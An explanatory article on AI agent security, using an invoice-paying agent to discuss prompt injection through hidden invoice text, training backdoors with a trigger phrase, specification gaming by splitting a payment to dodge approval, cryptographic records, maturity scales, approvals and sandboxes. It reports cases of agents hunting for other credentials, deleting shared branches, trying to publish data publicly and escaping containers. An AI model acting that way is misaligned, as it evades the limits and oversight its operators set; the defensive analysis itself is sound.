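# Security for AI agents: from no controls to cryptographically attested governance artefacts

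## AI agents, their risks and the cryptography needed

An AI agent is a model together with the software and tools that let it act outside itself. A language model alone only turns text into more text. In an agent, a surrounding program sends some of that text as a command to a bank or a database, for example, and feeds the reply back to the model for the next step. The agent can then move money or delete files without a person operating it. Each command is a tool call, a single request by an agent to a program, service or device. Agent security mostly means keeping tool calls within the limits the agent's owner set, and being able to show someone else later that they stayed within those limits.

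In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for cryptography and computer security, asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an "AI agent system" as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. A system may contain several sub-agents and run with little or no human oversight. The request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, so it excludes a chatbot that only explains how to pay an invoice and a search assistant that only reads documents before it answers. It also excludes people using agents to attack others, which is a different problem from an agent harming its own operator. In *Summary Analysis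 of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats.

### An agent that pays invoices

Take an invented company that lets an agent pay its suppliers for 90 days. The agent handles 20 invoices a day and makes 200 tool calls a day, so about ten calls per invoice: open the document, look up the supplier, match the purchase order, send the payment, file the result, and so on. Over the whole period that comes to 1,800 invoices and 18,000 calls. It is a long-running agent, meaning one that keeps acting for days, weeks or months and carries memory or credentials forward. The finance manager has given it four lines of policy:

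```
Agent: invoice agent, accounts payable
Pay only suppliers on the approved list
Any payment above $5,000 needs a person's approval
Valid for 90 days from the date of issue
```

A file like this is a governance artefact, a document or data object that states what an agent is, what it may do, who authorised it or what somebody decided about it. At this point it is only text in a folder, so anyone with access to the folder can change it, for example by adding a zero to the number on the third line.

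### Three ways for one payment to go wrong

Suppose that on day 12 the agent sends the company's bank a request to pay Harbour Paper $4,800 for invoice 417, and gives an account number. Harbour Paper is on the approved list and the amount is below $5,000, so no person has to review the request.

A thief may have added a sentence to the invoice, in white text on a white background, saying that Harbour Paper has changed banks and giving a new account number. The model receives both its operator's instructions and the invoice as text, and it copies the new account number into the call. The call names the right supplier but sends the money to the thief. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in a document or other material and follows it as an instruction.

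An attacker could also tamper with the model's training months before the company buys it, so that a harmless-looking phrase, such as a reference to "addendum C", makes the model substitute a particular account number. Security specialists call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the invoice, and testing the agent on ordinary invoices would not reveal the backdoor unless one of them happened to contain the phrase.

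The last version has no attacker. The invoice is for $9,600, the person who approves large payments is on holiday, and the agent's instructions are to clear each day's invoices by five o'clock. The model sends two payments of $4,800, and this call is the first. Everything in the call, including the account number, is correct. NIST gives specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose, as an example of this kind of risk. Splitting the payment is also an uninstructed action, one that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take.

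NIST's request lists three sources of risk: hostile input, a compromised model, and an uncompromised model that acts against its operator's interests. The request and its announcement draw the line between the first two differently. The request classes data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples from which a model learns, as an adversarial attack alongside prompt injection, and puts only deliberately placed backdoors in the second group. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which issued the request, published the announcement four days later. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* puts poisoned models under "insecure models" instead. This grouping is more useful to a company that buys its model from someone else, because it helps the company decide whether to check what the agent read or what the company installed.

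All three versions of the call name a listed supplier and an amount below the threshold, and all three comply with the four lines as the manager wrote them. To find out which version happened, an auditor would need records that nobody could have altered afterwards, showing what rules were in force, what the agent had read and what it had sent. Four cryptographic tools make such records possible, though they do not improve the model's behaviour.

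### Hashes and signatures

A hash function takes in a text and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest, which serves as a fingerprint of the text. One widely used function, SHA-256, accepts any text shorter than 2^64 bits and always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The four-line policy and the company's entire ledger would each produce a digest of that length. Computing a digest under NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) requires no secret, so anyone with the same text can compute the same digest. Changing $5,000 to $50,000 in the text will, with very high probability, change the digest.

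The fingerprint is useful because it is infeasible to find a text that produces a given digest, or to find two different texts that share one. The second property, collision resistance, matters more for a payment policy. Without it, a forger could write a strict policy and a lax one with the same digest, get the manager to accept the strict one, and then swap the files. Hash functions can lose this property over time. Researchers published a serious attack on the collision resistance of SHA-1, an older function, in 2005, and NIST plans to complete the move away from it by the end of 2030.

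A matching digest proves that the text is the same one from which someone earlier computed the digest. It doesn't show who computed it. If the digest is stored in the same folder as the policy, whoever adds the zero can also replace the digest.

A digital signature links the policy to the manager. She holds two long numbers called keys, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), signing the policy usually begins with hashing it. Her computer then feeds the digest and the private key into the signing algorithm, which produces the signature, a string of bits that is sent with the file. The bank hashes the file it receives and runs a verification algorithm on the digest, the signature and her public key. The algorithm either accepts or rejects the signature, and it rejects it if anyone changed even one character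 of the file after she signed.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. Third parties such as auditors can verify this too, so the manager cannot easily disown the policy later. NIST calls this non-repudiation.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the policy. It shows that the manager signed it only if two further conditions hold, which the mathematics can't guarantee. First, she must have kept the key secret. If it is stored on the server where the agent runs, and the agent's software can read it, the agent could have written and signed its own policy. Second, the bank must know that the public key is hers. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a short file that ties a public key to its owner and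 is signed by a certification authority, an organisation that both sides trust to have checked whose key it is. The bank's confidence in the manager's signature therefore depends on its confidence in the authority's.

NIST does not expect the algorithms in the 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two replacement standards, approved in August 2024, that are intended to withstand one. A company that wants its signed policy to count as evidence many years from now has reason to care which standard it used.

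### Chains and trees

A signature covers one text, but an agent that makes 18,000 calls leaves 18,000 records, and the whole list must be checked to confirm that it is intact, in order and complete. A hash chain makes this possible by including in each record the digest of the one before. If the four lines of the policy are treated as four records, record two holds line two and the digest of record one, record three holds line three and the digest of record two, and record four holds line four and the digest of record three. A final digest of record four therefore covers all four records. NIST's *Hash chain* explains that tampering can be detected because a changed block no longer matches the digest stored in the next.

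Hashing takes little computation, so a forger who alters the first record can recompute the digest in the second, then the one in the third, and so on until the chain is consistent again. The forged chain will end in a different digest, but only someone who holds an earlier copy of the last digest, stored where the forger cannot reach it, can detect this. The same copy is needed to detect that records were reordered or removed, including from the end. A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

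Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that the record of call 40 belongs under the final digest, an auditor has to work through the 17,960 records that came after it. A Merkle tree removes most of that work by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of digests, until a single digest, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact recipe, which for the four policy lines comes out as follows (H is the hash function and || joins two strings):

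```
L1 = H(0x00 || line 1)       L2 = H(0x00 || line 2)
L3 = H(0x00 || line 3)       L4 = H(0x00 || line 4)
A  = H(0x01 || L1 || L2)     B  = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
root = H(0x01 || A || B)
```

The byte 0x00 marks a digest of a line and 0x01 marks a digest of other digests, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

Records go in, then, and one root comes out, which the manager can sign. Two sorts of proof follow from it. Say Harbour Paper wants to know whether the $5,000 rule is really in the policy, and the manager would rather not send the rest. She sends line 3 together with L4 and A. The supplier hashes line 3 to get L3, combines it with L4 to get B, combines A with B, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, the line is in the tree. The work grows very slowly with the size of the list: for all 18,000 call records such an inclusion proof needs at most 15 digests,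 or 480 bytes with SHA-256. (The lines she held back are not quite secret, by the way. A curious supplier can hash "Valid for 30 days from the date of issue", then 60, then 90, and see which one gives L4. Adding a random string to each line before hashing prevents this.)

The other sort is a consistency proof, which shows that a later tree contains an earlier one unchanged and has only grown at the end. An auditor who noted the root on day 30, after 6,000 calls, can use a consistency proof of at most 16 digests on day 90 to check that those 6,000 records are unchanged. As with the chain, the check depends entirely on the root that the auditor noted. Laurie and colleagues concede that whoever keeps the tree could show different versions to different people, and that their design does not prevent this.

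### A valid signature on a false statement

Suppose the manager signs a file that reads "I checked the bank account of every supplier on the approved list", but she checked none of them. The signature will still pass the bank's verification, because the algorithm uses only the text, the signature and a public key, and none of these shows whether she checked the accounts. It would also pass if she had made an honest mistake. Similarly, if the agent's software has its own signing key, it will sign "paid Harbour Paper, invoice 417" after the prompt injection just as it would have before, and the record will be authentic but wrong.

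The web has had this problem on a large scale. Browsers decide whether they have reached the real site by checking a certificate signed by a certification authority. Sometimes an authority issues a certificate it should not have, and the browser's signature check cannot catch the error because the authority really did sign it. Certificate Transparency, the scheme for which Laurie and colleagues wrote their recipe, addresses this by putting certificates into public logs, where site owners can look for ones they never requested. The logs make it more likely that an interested party will notice a wrongly issued certificate, but they do not stop an authority from signing one.

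A signature does change what happens after the notice. If the manager's statement turns out to be false, it can be traced to her, and she cannot plausibly claim that the text was different. This gives her a reason to check the accounts before she signs, but doesn't guarantee that she will.

### Three meanings of attestation

The term "attestation" is common in the literature on agent security, where it has at least three meanings that share little beyond someone or something vouching for a claim.

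Auditors and compliance departments use "attestation" to mean a sign-off. The finance manager reads the test results, decides that the agent meets the company's requirements, and says so. NIST's glossary, using wording from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, defines this sense as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements. The statement can be signed on paper, without cryptography. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an entry from a European data-infrastructure project, adds that such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. It also separates a declaration, which a party makes about itself, from certification by an outsider. The manager's sign-off is a declaration, the weaker of the two, because the agent belongs to her own company.

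Software engineers usually use "attestation" to mean a signed digital statement. FOSSA's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a company that sells software supply-chain tools, describes it as a signed statement about the properties or origins of a piece of software. For the invoice agent, it might be a small file carrying the manager's signature and stating that the policy with a given digest applies to this agent. A machine can check the file instantly, but a script can produce it just as fast, and the signature alone does not show whether a person made a decision first.

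People who work on secure hardware use "attestation" to mean a report from a chip. The same NIST glossary describes a digital signature over measurements that the hardware stores securely. Whoever asked for the report then validates both the signature and the measurements. A measurement is typically a digest of software that the machine has loaded. This process is remote attestation, and "attestation" alone is best kept for the broader idea of a signed claim by an identified party that someone else can check. The relying party is the person or system that checks the claim and uses the result to decide whether to trust the agent. In the invoice example, that could be the bank.

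*Attestation*, an older paper by Sheehy, Coker and colleagues, defines attesting as making a claim about a target's properties by supplying evidence to an appraiser. In each case, then, the bank should ask what evidence it has and what that evidence supports. The evidence behind the manager's sign-off is whatever she read before she decided, and the bank will probably never see it. The engineers' file is good evidence of who made the claim but, unless something else is attached, no evidence that the claim is right. The chip's report is direct evidence of which program loaded, but not of the program's merits. If the model has the "addendum C" backdoor, the chip will correctly report the digest of the backdoored model.

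## Security practices in use, from none to signed evidence

Security practice for AI agents falls roughly into six levels: no controls, instructions in the prompt only, approvals and isolation, an identity for the agent with rule checks outside the model, signed policies and records, and hardware-attested execution. With no controls, a company might give an agent a password, leave it to process invoices, and have no evidence to offer its bank. With hardware-attested execution, the company can offer a chip's report on the agent's software, which is about the most evidence it could provide. This ordering is for readability and is not an official scale.

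### The invoice agent at each level

With no controls, the agent logs in to the bank as the finance manager. It can do whatever she can, which probably includes adding suppliers and changing their account numbers. All three versions of the Harbour Paper call go through, and the bank logs the payment as hers, so an auditor could not tell whether a person or a program sent the money.

The easiest improvement is to paste the four lines of policy into the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work. This helps somewhat, because a capable model will normally refuse to pay a supplier who isn't on the list. But only the model applies the rule, and a hidden sentence like the thief's may override it. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a digest from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, summarises comments that companies and researchers sent to NIST after its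 January request. Two research organisations among the commenters cite attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

Approvals and isolation enforce some limits outside the model. The surrounding program holds any payment above $5,000 until a person approves it. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that lets it reach the mailbox, the ledger and the bank but not other resources, such as the payroll files. A single payment of $9,600 waits until the approver is back from holiday, whatever the model has read. The two payments of $4,800 and the payment to the thief still go through because none exceeds $5,000.

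The company can then give the agent its own bank login, which can make payments but can't edit the supplier list. It can also put a policy enforcement point between the agent and the bank, a program outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call according to written rules. If those rules are just the manager's four lines as written, the program will allow all three versions of the call. If the approved list holds account numbers as well as names, the program will refuse the thief's number, whether a hidden sentence or a backdoor put it there. A rule that adds up all payments for the same invoice will catch the second $4,800 payment.

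At the level of signed policies and records, the manager signs the policy, so the enforcement point can reject a copy in which somebody has added a zero. The enforcement point also signs a receipt for every call, recording what the agent requested and what the program decided, and links the 18,000 receipts in a hash chain. Apart from protecting the policy file, these measures don't stop any payment that the unsigned rules would have allowed. They do let an outside auditor find out on day 90 which account number the agent sent on day 12 and which rules were in force, provided that somebody outside the company's control has kept a copy of the chain's latest digest.

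She still has to trust the program that signed the receipts. An administrator could swap in a version that signs "refused" and sends the money anyway. Hardware-attested execution addresses this by running the enforcement point in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. This environment can produce a remote attestation, which lets the bank check that the program holding the signing key is the one the manager approved.

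### What agent products document

There seems to be no public count of companies at each level, and the most careful evidence is about products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms that businesses use to automate their own work. The table lists some of the index's counts next to the nearest of the six levels. An agent can appear in more than one of the table's counts, so they do not add up to 30.

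| What the documentation describes | Products (of 30) | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrails found | 9 | No controls, or none disclosed |
| Confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands | 3 | Approvals |
| Confirmation only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments | 4 | Approvals |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 | Isolation |
| Stable identifying text and network addresses that websites can check | 7 | Identity |
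| A digital signature on each web request | 1 | Signed records, in part |

These counts cover only what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, so their data do not distinguish a product with an undocumented sandbox from one with no sandbox. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive replies for only four of the 30 products. The true share of products with isolation could therefore be well above nine in 30, but a buyer with only the documentation cannot tell which of the other 21 have it. The study also excluded companies' internal tools and agents built for a single field.

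The business platforms are the most like the invoice agent, and they leave much of the security work to the customer. Seven of the 13 describe ways to set up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues studied closely, requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. An invoice agent would probably start this way whenever a new invoice arrives, so the finance manager would need to check whether hers requires approval.

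Agent products are even less consistent in how they identify themselves to websites. Seven publish details that let websites recognise their traffic, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each web request. The receiving site can check the signature against a published key to confirm where the request came from, but not whether the user wanted it.

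Monitoring varies just as much. Ten products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and the model's reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify customers when they reach a usage limit. An on-screen trace is a good way to find mistakes, but to use it in a dispute with the vendor, the customer would also need some assurance that the vendor had not edited it.

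### What companies recommend and what they report doing

NIST's request drew more than 930 comments, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Lam cover over 80 that they consider substantive, most from companies and trade associations. These commenters most often recommend least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task needs), isolation, and checks while the agent runs. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, argue for at least one layer outside the model that applies fixed rules. On the six-level ordering, professional opinion therefore centres on identity and rule checks.

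Companies may recommend controls that they don't use themselves. Perplexity is one of the companies that asked NIST for an enforcement layer outside the model. Its own browser agent, Comet, is among the most autonomous products in the Index, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandboxing or containment for it beyond measures against prompt injection. They used only public documents and closed their data about two months before the comment period ended, so Perplexity may have had more in place than they found. Even so, its comment to NIST is poor evidence of what Comet does. Commercial interest also influences some of the recommendations. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities".

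A few comments describe existing products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told NIST that it gives users plan reviews, approval workflows and configurable tool permissions, and builds models to pause before high-impact actions. Most of these controls fall under approvals and isolation. The pausing depends on the model, so it offers the same kind of protection as an instruction in the prompt, though training may make it more reliable.

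Signed evidence appears in the comments mainly as a proposal. Cloudflare suggests cryptographic proof of an agent's permissions, the OpenID Foundation suggests signed metadata, and a project called JACS offers signed messages between agents. BSA, a software trade association, asked NIST to study "cryptographic chains of custody" that would document what an agent may do, which suggests that its members don't yet use them routinely. Even ordinary logging is immature. The commenters call monitoring essential, but several say that standards for it are underdeveloped.

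Riggs and colleagues summarize the comments as showing wide agreement that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents. Commenters also agreed that familiar cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but are inadequate without adaptation. If the commenters are right about adoption, any survey of agents in use will miss the most cautious companies, which have not deployed any.

Survey figures on companies that run agents are hard to compare. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) collects several of them. A March 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium found that 38% of organisations monitor their AI traffic from end to end (prompts, tool calls and outputs), and only 17% monitor what agents send to one another. In another 2026 survey, half of the organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business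 day. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi call this an attestation deficit, meaning that the organisation has policies but can't show in time that it enforced them.

These numbers are second-hand and lack sample sizes, and they come from a paper that proposes an untested system to close the gap. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi are also sometimes careless, giving 47.1% once as the share of agents that companies actively monitor and once as the share that they don't. The low monitoring figures fit what commenters told NIST, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

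The paper details IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute conducted across 602 organisations in 16 countries. Of the organisations that had suffered an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls. Without the corresponding figure for organisations that had no breach, the 92% figure is weak evidence of how common access controls are or how much they help. The trend over time is more informative. Five of the six governance controls that IBM measured in both 2025 and 2026 became less common. Some companies have evidently dropped controls they used to have, rather than moving steadily towards signed evidence.

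Many companies also have agents at the lowest level without having decided to. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents* presents a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range groups firms with one such agent with firms that have ninety, and Zenity has a commercial interest in the topic because it sells software for governing agents. Still, a clerk in accounts payable could easily connect an agent to the supplier mailbox, and the finance manager's four lines would not apply to it.

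### OWASP's maturity scale

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free guidance on software security, has its own scale. The scale has two axes and appears in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a guide to securing and governing autonomous AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes the scale as Ariel Fogel presented it in June 2026. Fogel is one of the leaders of the work and a researcher at the security company Pillar Security.

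The first axis describes what an organisation runs, in six tiers. AT0 is shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval. AT1 is an assistant inside a vendor's product, and AT2 is an AI platform that works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code. At AT3, staff configure agents on a platform that needs little or no programming. At AT4, agents write and execute code. At AT5, the organisation builds its own agents and controls their identity, tools and boundaries.

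The second axis grades governance from 0 to 3. At Level 0, the organisation has not recognised that agents bring risks of their own. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects with no defined limits on what the agent may decide. At Level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner and logs, and it requires human involvement in high-impact decisions, but it monitors only periodically. At Level 3, it monitors continuously, can pause its agents with a kill switch, and enforces machine-readable rules.

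If the company's own developers wrote the invoice agent, it is in tier AT5. The four lines and the approval rule would put the company's governance at about Level 2, as long as somebody owns the agent and keeps logs. OWASP marks each combination of tier and level green, yellow or red, where red means the organisation has deployed an agent without adequate governance. A company in a red cell can invest in controls designed for agents or reduce what the agent may do. The invoice company could reduce the agent's role by letting it only prepare payments, which a person then sends.

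Rating an agent's power separately from the quality of its governance is clearly better than using a single scale, because a vendor's assistant that drafts e-mails does not need the same controls as an agent that can move money. The power axis is slightly inconsistent, though, because shadow AI (AT0) describes a lack of oversight while the other tiers describe kinds of system. A code-writing agent that an employee runs secretly therefore belongs in both AT0 and AT4.

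The definitions of the four governance levels also do not require a record that an outsider could check. Infosecurity Magazine says agents need better identity management, including cryptographic attestation, but a company could meet the description of Level 3 with logs that its own administrator can rewrite.

Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) compares OWASP's scale with others, including those from the training organisation SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance. SANS uses three pillars and five stages, while the Alliance uses twelve categories and five levels. A company that reports being "at level three" therefore conveys very little unless it names the model. The *Agentic AI Security Capability Maturity Model* (2026) bases its three lower levels on controls observed at well-run organisations. It bases its highest level on capabilities that vendors were shipping,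 or had specified, by May 2026, rather than on observed practice.

### Prevention and proof

A company higher on these scales is not necessarily safer, although all of them, including the six levels, encourage that idea. For example, two companies might both run an invoice agent. At the first, the agent works in a tight sandbox, and the bank accepts its payments only to a fixed list of account numbers and only up to the invoice total. A thief would have great difficulty robbing this company, but it deletes its logs every night, so it could never prove to an auditor that it had kept to its policy. At the second, the enforcement point signs and chains a receipt for each of the 18,000 calls, but its only rule is to allow everything. That rule would not prevent a theft, though the company could use the receipts to show an auditor exactly how it happened.

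The six levels rank the second company above the first, which is plainly wrong for deciding where to entrust $4,800. A company may be good at prevention, which limits the harmful calls its agent can complete, but weak on proof, which is what outsiders can establish afterwards, or the reverse. Most of the prevention in the six levels is in place once a company has rule checks outside the model. Signatures and hardware mainly add proof, though they also protect the policy and the enforcement program from tampering.

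Proof also helps prevent later thefts, because a company that knows how the thief got paid can fix the right thing. With ordinary software, an investigator can often reproduce the fault by rerunning the program. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that this may fail with AI, because a system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they also warned that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection altogether. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to examine how logging should change and may extend its log-management guide to cover forensic evidence from AI systems. For now, companies have to work out for themselves which records to keep.

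A company also has to keep its logs long enough and somewhere safe. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, says that an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. In that time the invoice agent would have handled 1,440 invoices and made 14,400 calls, and a company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the record of the first wrong payment. The piece recommends relying on the log of the system that receives the agent's requests, in this case the bank's, because the agent does not write it. Mitiga has products to sell, but the reasoning holds, because the agent's note that it "paid Harbour Paper" is only a claim, whereas the bank's entry shows the account number.

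Another weakness of scales like OWASP's is that companies usually rate themselves. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme imagines two organisations that both claim Level 3. One relies on its own staff's assessment, while the other had outsiders attack its systems and published evidence that anyone can reproduce. Both land in the same cell of OWASP's table. Saleme would add a third axis for the type of evidence behind a claim, using five classes from an evaluation of payment systems for agents. The weakest is reading the documentation, followed by watching how a system responds to a request at the point of entry, then watching what happens when the payment settles. The two strongest involve replaying attacks and confirming that separate contexts stay isolated.

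Each class limits what a company may claim. Suppose a tester asks the invoice agent's enforcement point to send $6,000 without approval, and it refuses. The company may claim that the enforcement point refused that request, but not that nobody can pay more than $5,000 without approval, because the tester did not check whether the money could leave by another route, such as two smaller payments.

By this standard, most of the evidence about agent products is weak, and the Index itself belongs to the lowest class because it is a study of documents. Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing documented for only three of the 30 products: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. HubSpot names an outside firm that tried to break into Breeze, but it has published neither the method nor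 the results, so customers cannot tell whether Breeze passed.

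## Permissions, human approval and isolation

To restrain an agent, companies usually start with measures that need no cryptography. They limit the agent's tools, require a person to approve some actions, run the agent in isolation and restrict the network addresses it can reach. These measures work outside the model, so they still apply when a planted instruction or a backdoor has compromised it. All of them are weaker for the invoice agent, because it has to be able to send money.

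### Limited permissions

The company can leave out any tool the invoice agent doesn't need, such as one for editing the supplier list. If a thief's invoice then contains a hidden instruction to add a supplier, the agent cannot carry it out, even if the model outputs a call to the missing tool.

Limiting an agent's tools doesn't help when the harmful action needs the same tool as the useful one. The payment tool that sends $4,800 to Harbour Paper can also send $4,800 to the thief. To allow the first payment and block the second, the company has to check the details of each call against written rules.

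An agent may also find permissions that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its programming agent, Claude Code. In one, the agent hit a login error and began searching the machine's files and settings for other access tokens. In another, a user asked it to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it set about deleting the ones on the shared server. Anthropic attributes such cases to an overeager model, not to an attacker. If the finance manager has saved her own bank password in a file that the invoice agent can read, the agent's restricted login offers little protection.

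Users also loosen permissions to save time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule to approve some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

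### Approval prompts

An approval prompt holds an action until a person allows it. That person can catch problems that are hard to describe in a rule, such as an invoice for paper that never arrived. The prompt also gives the company a last chance to stop an expensive mistake. Wallsten and Lam note that Docusign's comment to NIST used the scenario of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

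If the manager had to approve all 200 calls the invoice agent makes each day, at ten seconds each, she would spend about 33 minutes a day on approvals, or 50 hours over the 90 days. Ten seconds is not long enough to open invoice 417 and compare its account number with the one on file. She is also unlikely to read the 180th request as carefully as the first, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command,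 though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If the manager performed like these testers, she would catch about 17% of the bad calls among her first 50 approvals each day and 5% among the other 150, or roughly 8% overall. This estimate is crude because the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, while she would be guarding her employer's money. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an automated replacement for these prompts.

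Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public programming interface. Experienced users approved fewer steps one by one, but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. This way of supervising may suit a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but it suits payments less well because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

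People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the gap probably has nothing to do with safety, since users may reject a harmless plan if they want the work done differently. The $5,000 threshold applies the same idea to invoices. If one invoice in twenty exceeds it, the manager gets one request a day and has time to phone the supplier, but nobody reviews smaller payments, even one of $4,800.

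The approval request should also show the manager the account number from the agent's tool call next to the one on the supplier list, because a misled agent may describe a theft as a routine payment.

Anthropic's remedy for approval fatigue is to have a second model handle most approvals. In auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, a classifier checks potentially harmful actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't lead it to a bad decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In a separate Anthropic test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a related remark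 by the user as permission. It could similarly treat an instruction to clear the day's invoices by five o'clock as permission to split a payment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Containers and virtual machines

Isolation mainly limits the damage from code that the agent runs. Suppose the invoice agent writes a program to extract figures from an oddly formatted invoice, and the program deletes every file it can reach. In a sandbox, it can reach only the files that the company put there.

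Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. A container has its own files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. A virtual machine has its own kernel. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, an engineer's blog post on shayon.dev, the shared kernel has 40 million lines of code, and every request from a program to the kernel is a way into that code. A single flaw in the kernel, for example in how it reads a malformed network packet, affects every container on the machine.

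Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argues in *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026) that containers sharing a kernel are a particular problem for agents. Agents write their own code, run arbitrary commands and probe their surroundings in unpredictable ways, so one may break out of its container through a flaw in the kernel. It could then reach the files, credentials and network connections of every other container on that machine. Cognition therefore runs each Devin session in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

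The argument for virtual machines is strongest when unrelated customers share a server. If a vendor runs invoice agents for fifty companies in containers on one server, an escape from one container could expose the bank credentials of the other forty-nine companies. With virtual machines, the attacker would also have to defeat the hypervisor, the software that keeps the machines apart. Hypervisors present a much smaller target, but they can have flaws too, so Cognition's claim that there is "no path" from one session to another is too strong.

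Cognition gives no figures for how often agents escape from containers, and it profits when customers decide that building their own system is too hard. But Docker, which is best known for containers, has made the same choice. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that its sandboxes run each agent in a separate microVM, whereas containers share a kernel.

The extra protection took Cognition over a year of engineering, according to its *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026). Virtual machines also suit long-running agents, because Cognition can save a machine's complete state, shut it down and resume it later, which it says containers can't do reliably. The invoice agent could wait this way for an approver who is on holiday.

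Neither kind of sandbox stops the payment to the thief, because the money leaves through the bank connection the company opened on purpose. More generally, Anthropic says that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Each new capability also needs its own configuration, so sandboxes take continual upkeep.

### Network allowlists

An allowlist contains the network addresses that an agent may contact, and the sandbox blocks all others. The invoice agent's allowlist would contain the addresses of the mail server, the ledger and the bank. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to upload the supplier list to a thief's website, the connection fails.

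An address, however, identifies only a server, and not who ends up with the money or the data. The bank's address is the same whether the agent pays Harbour Paper or the thief, and the mail server can deliver the supplier list to anyone with an e-mail account. Code-hosting sites present the same problem, since, as Anthropic notes, the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it lands. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but an allowlist that included the site for ordinary work would have let it through.

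### Why training a model to refuse is not enough

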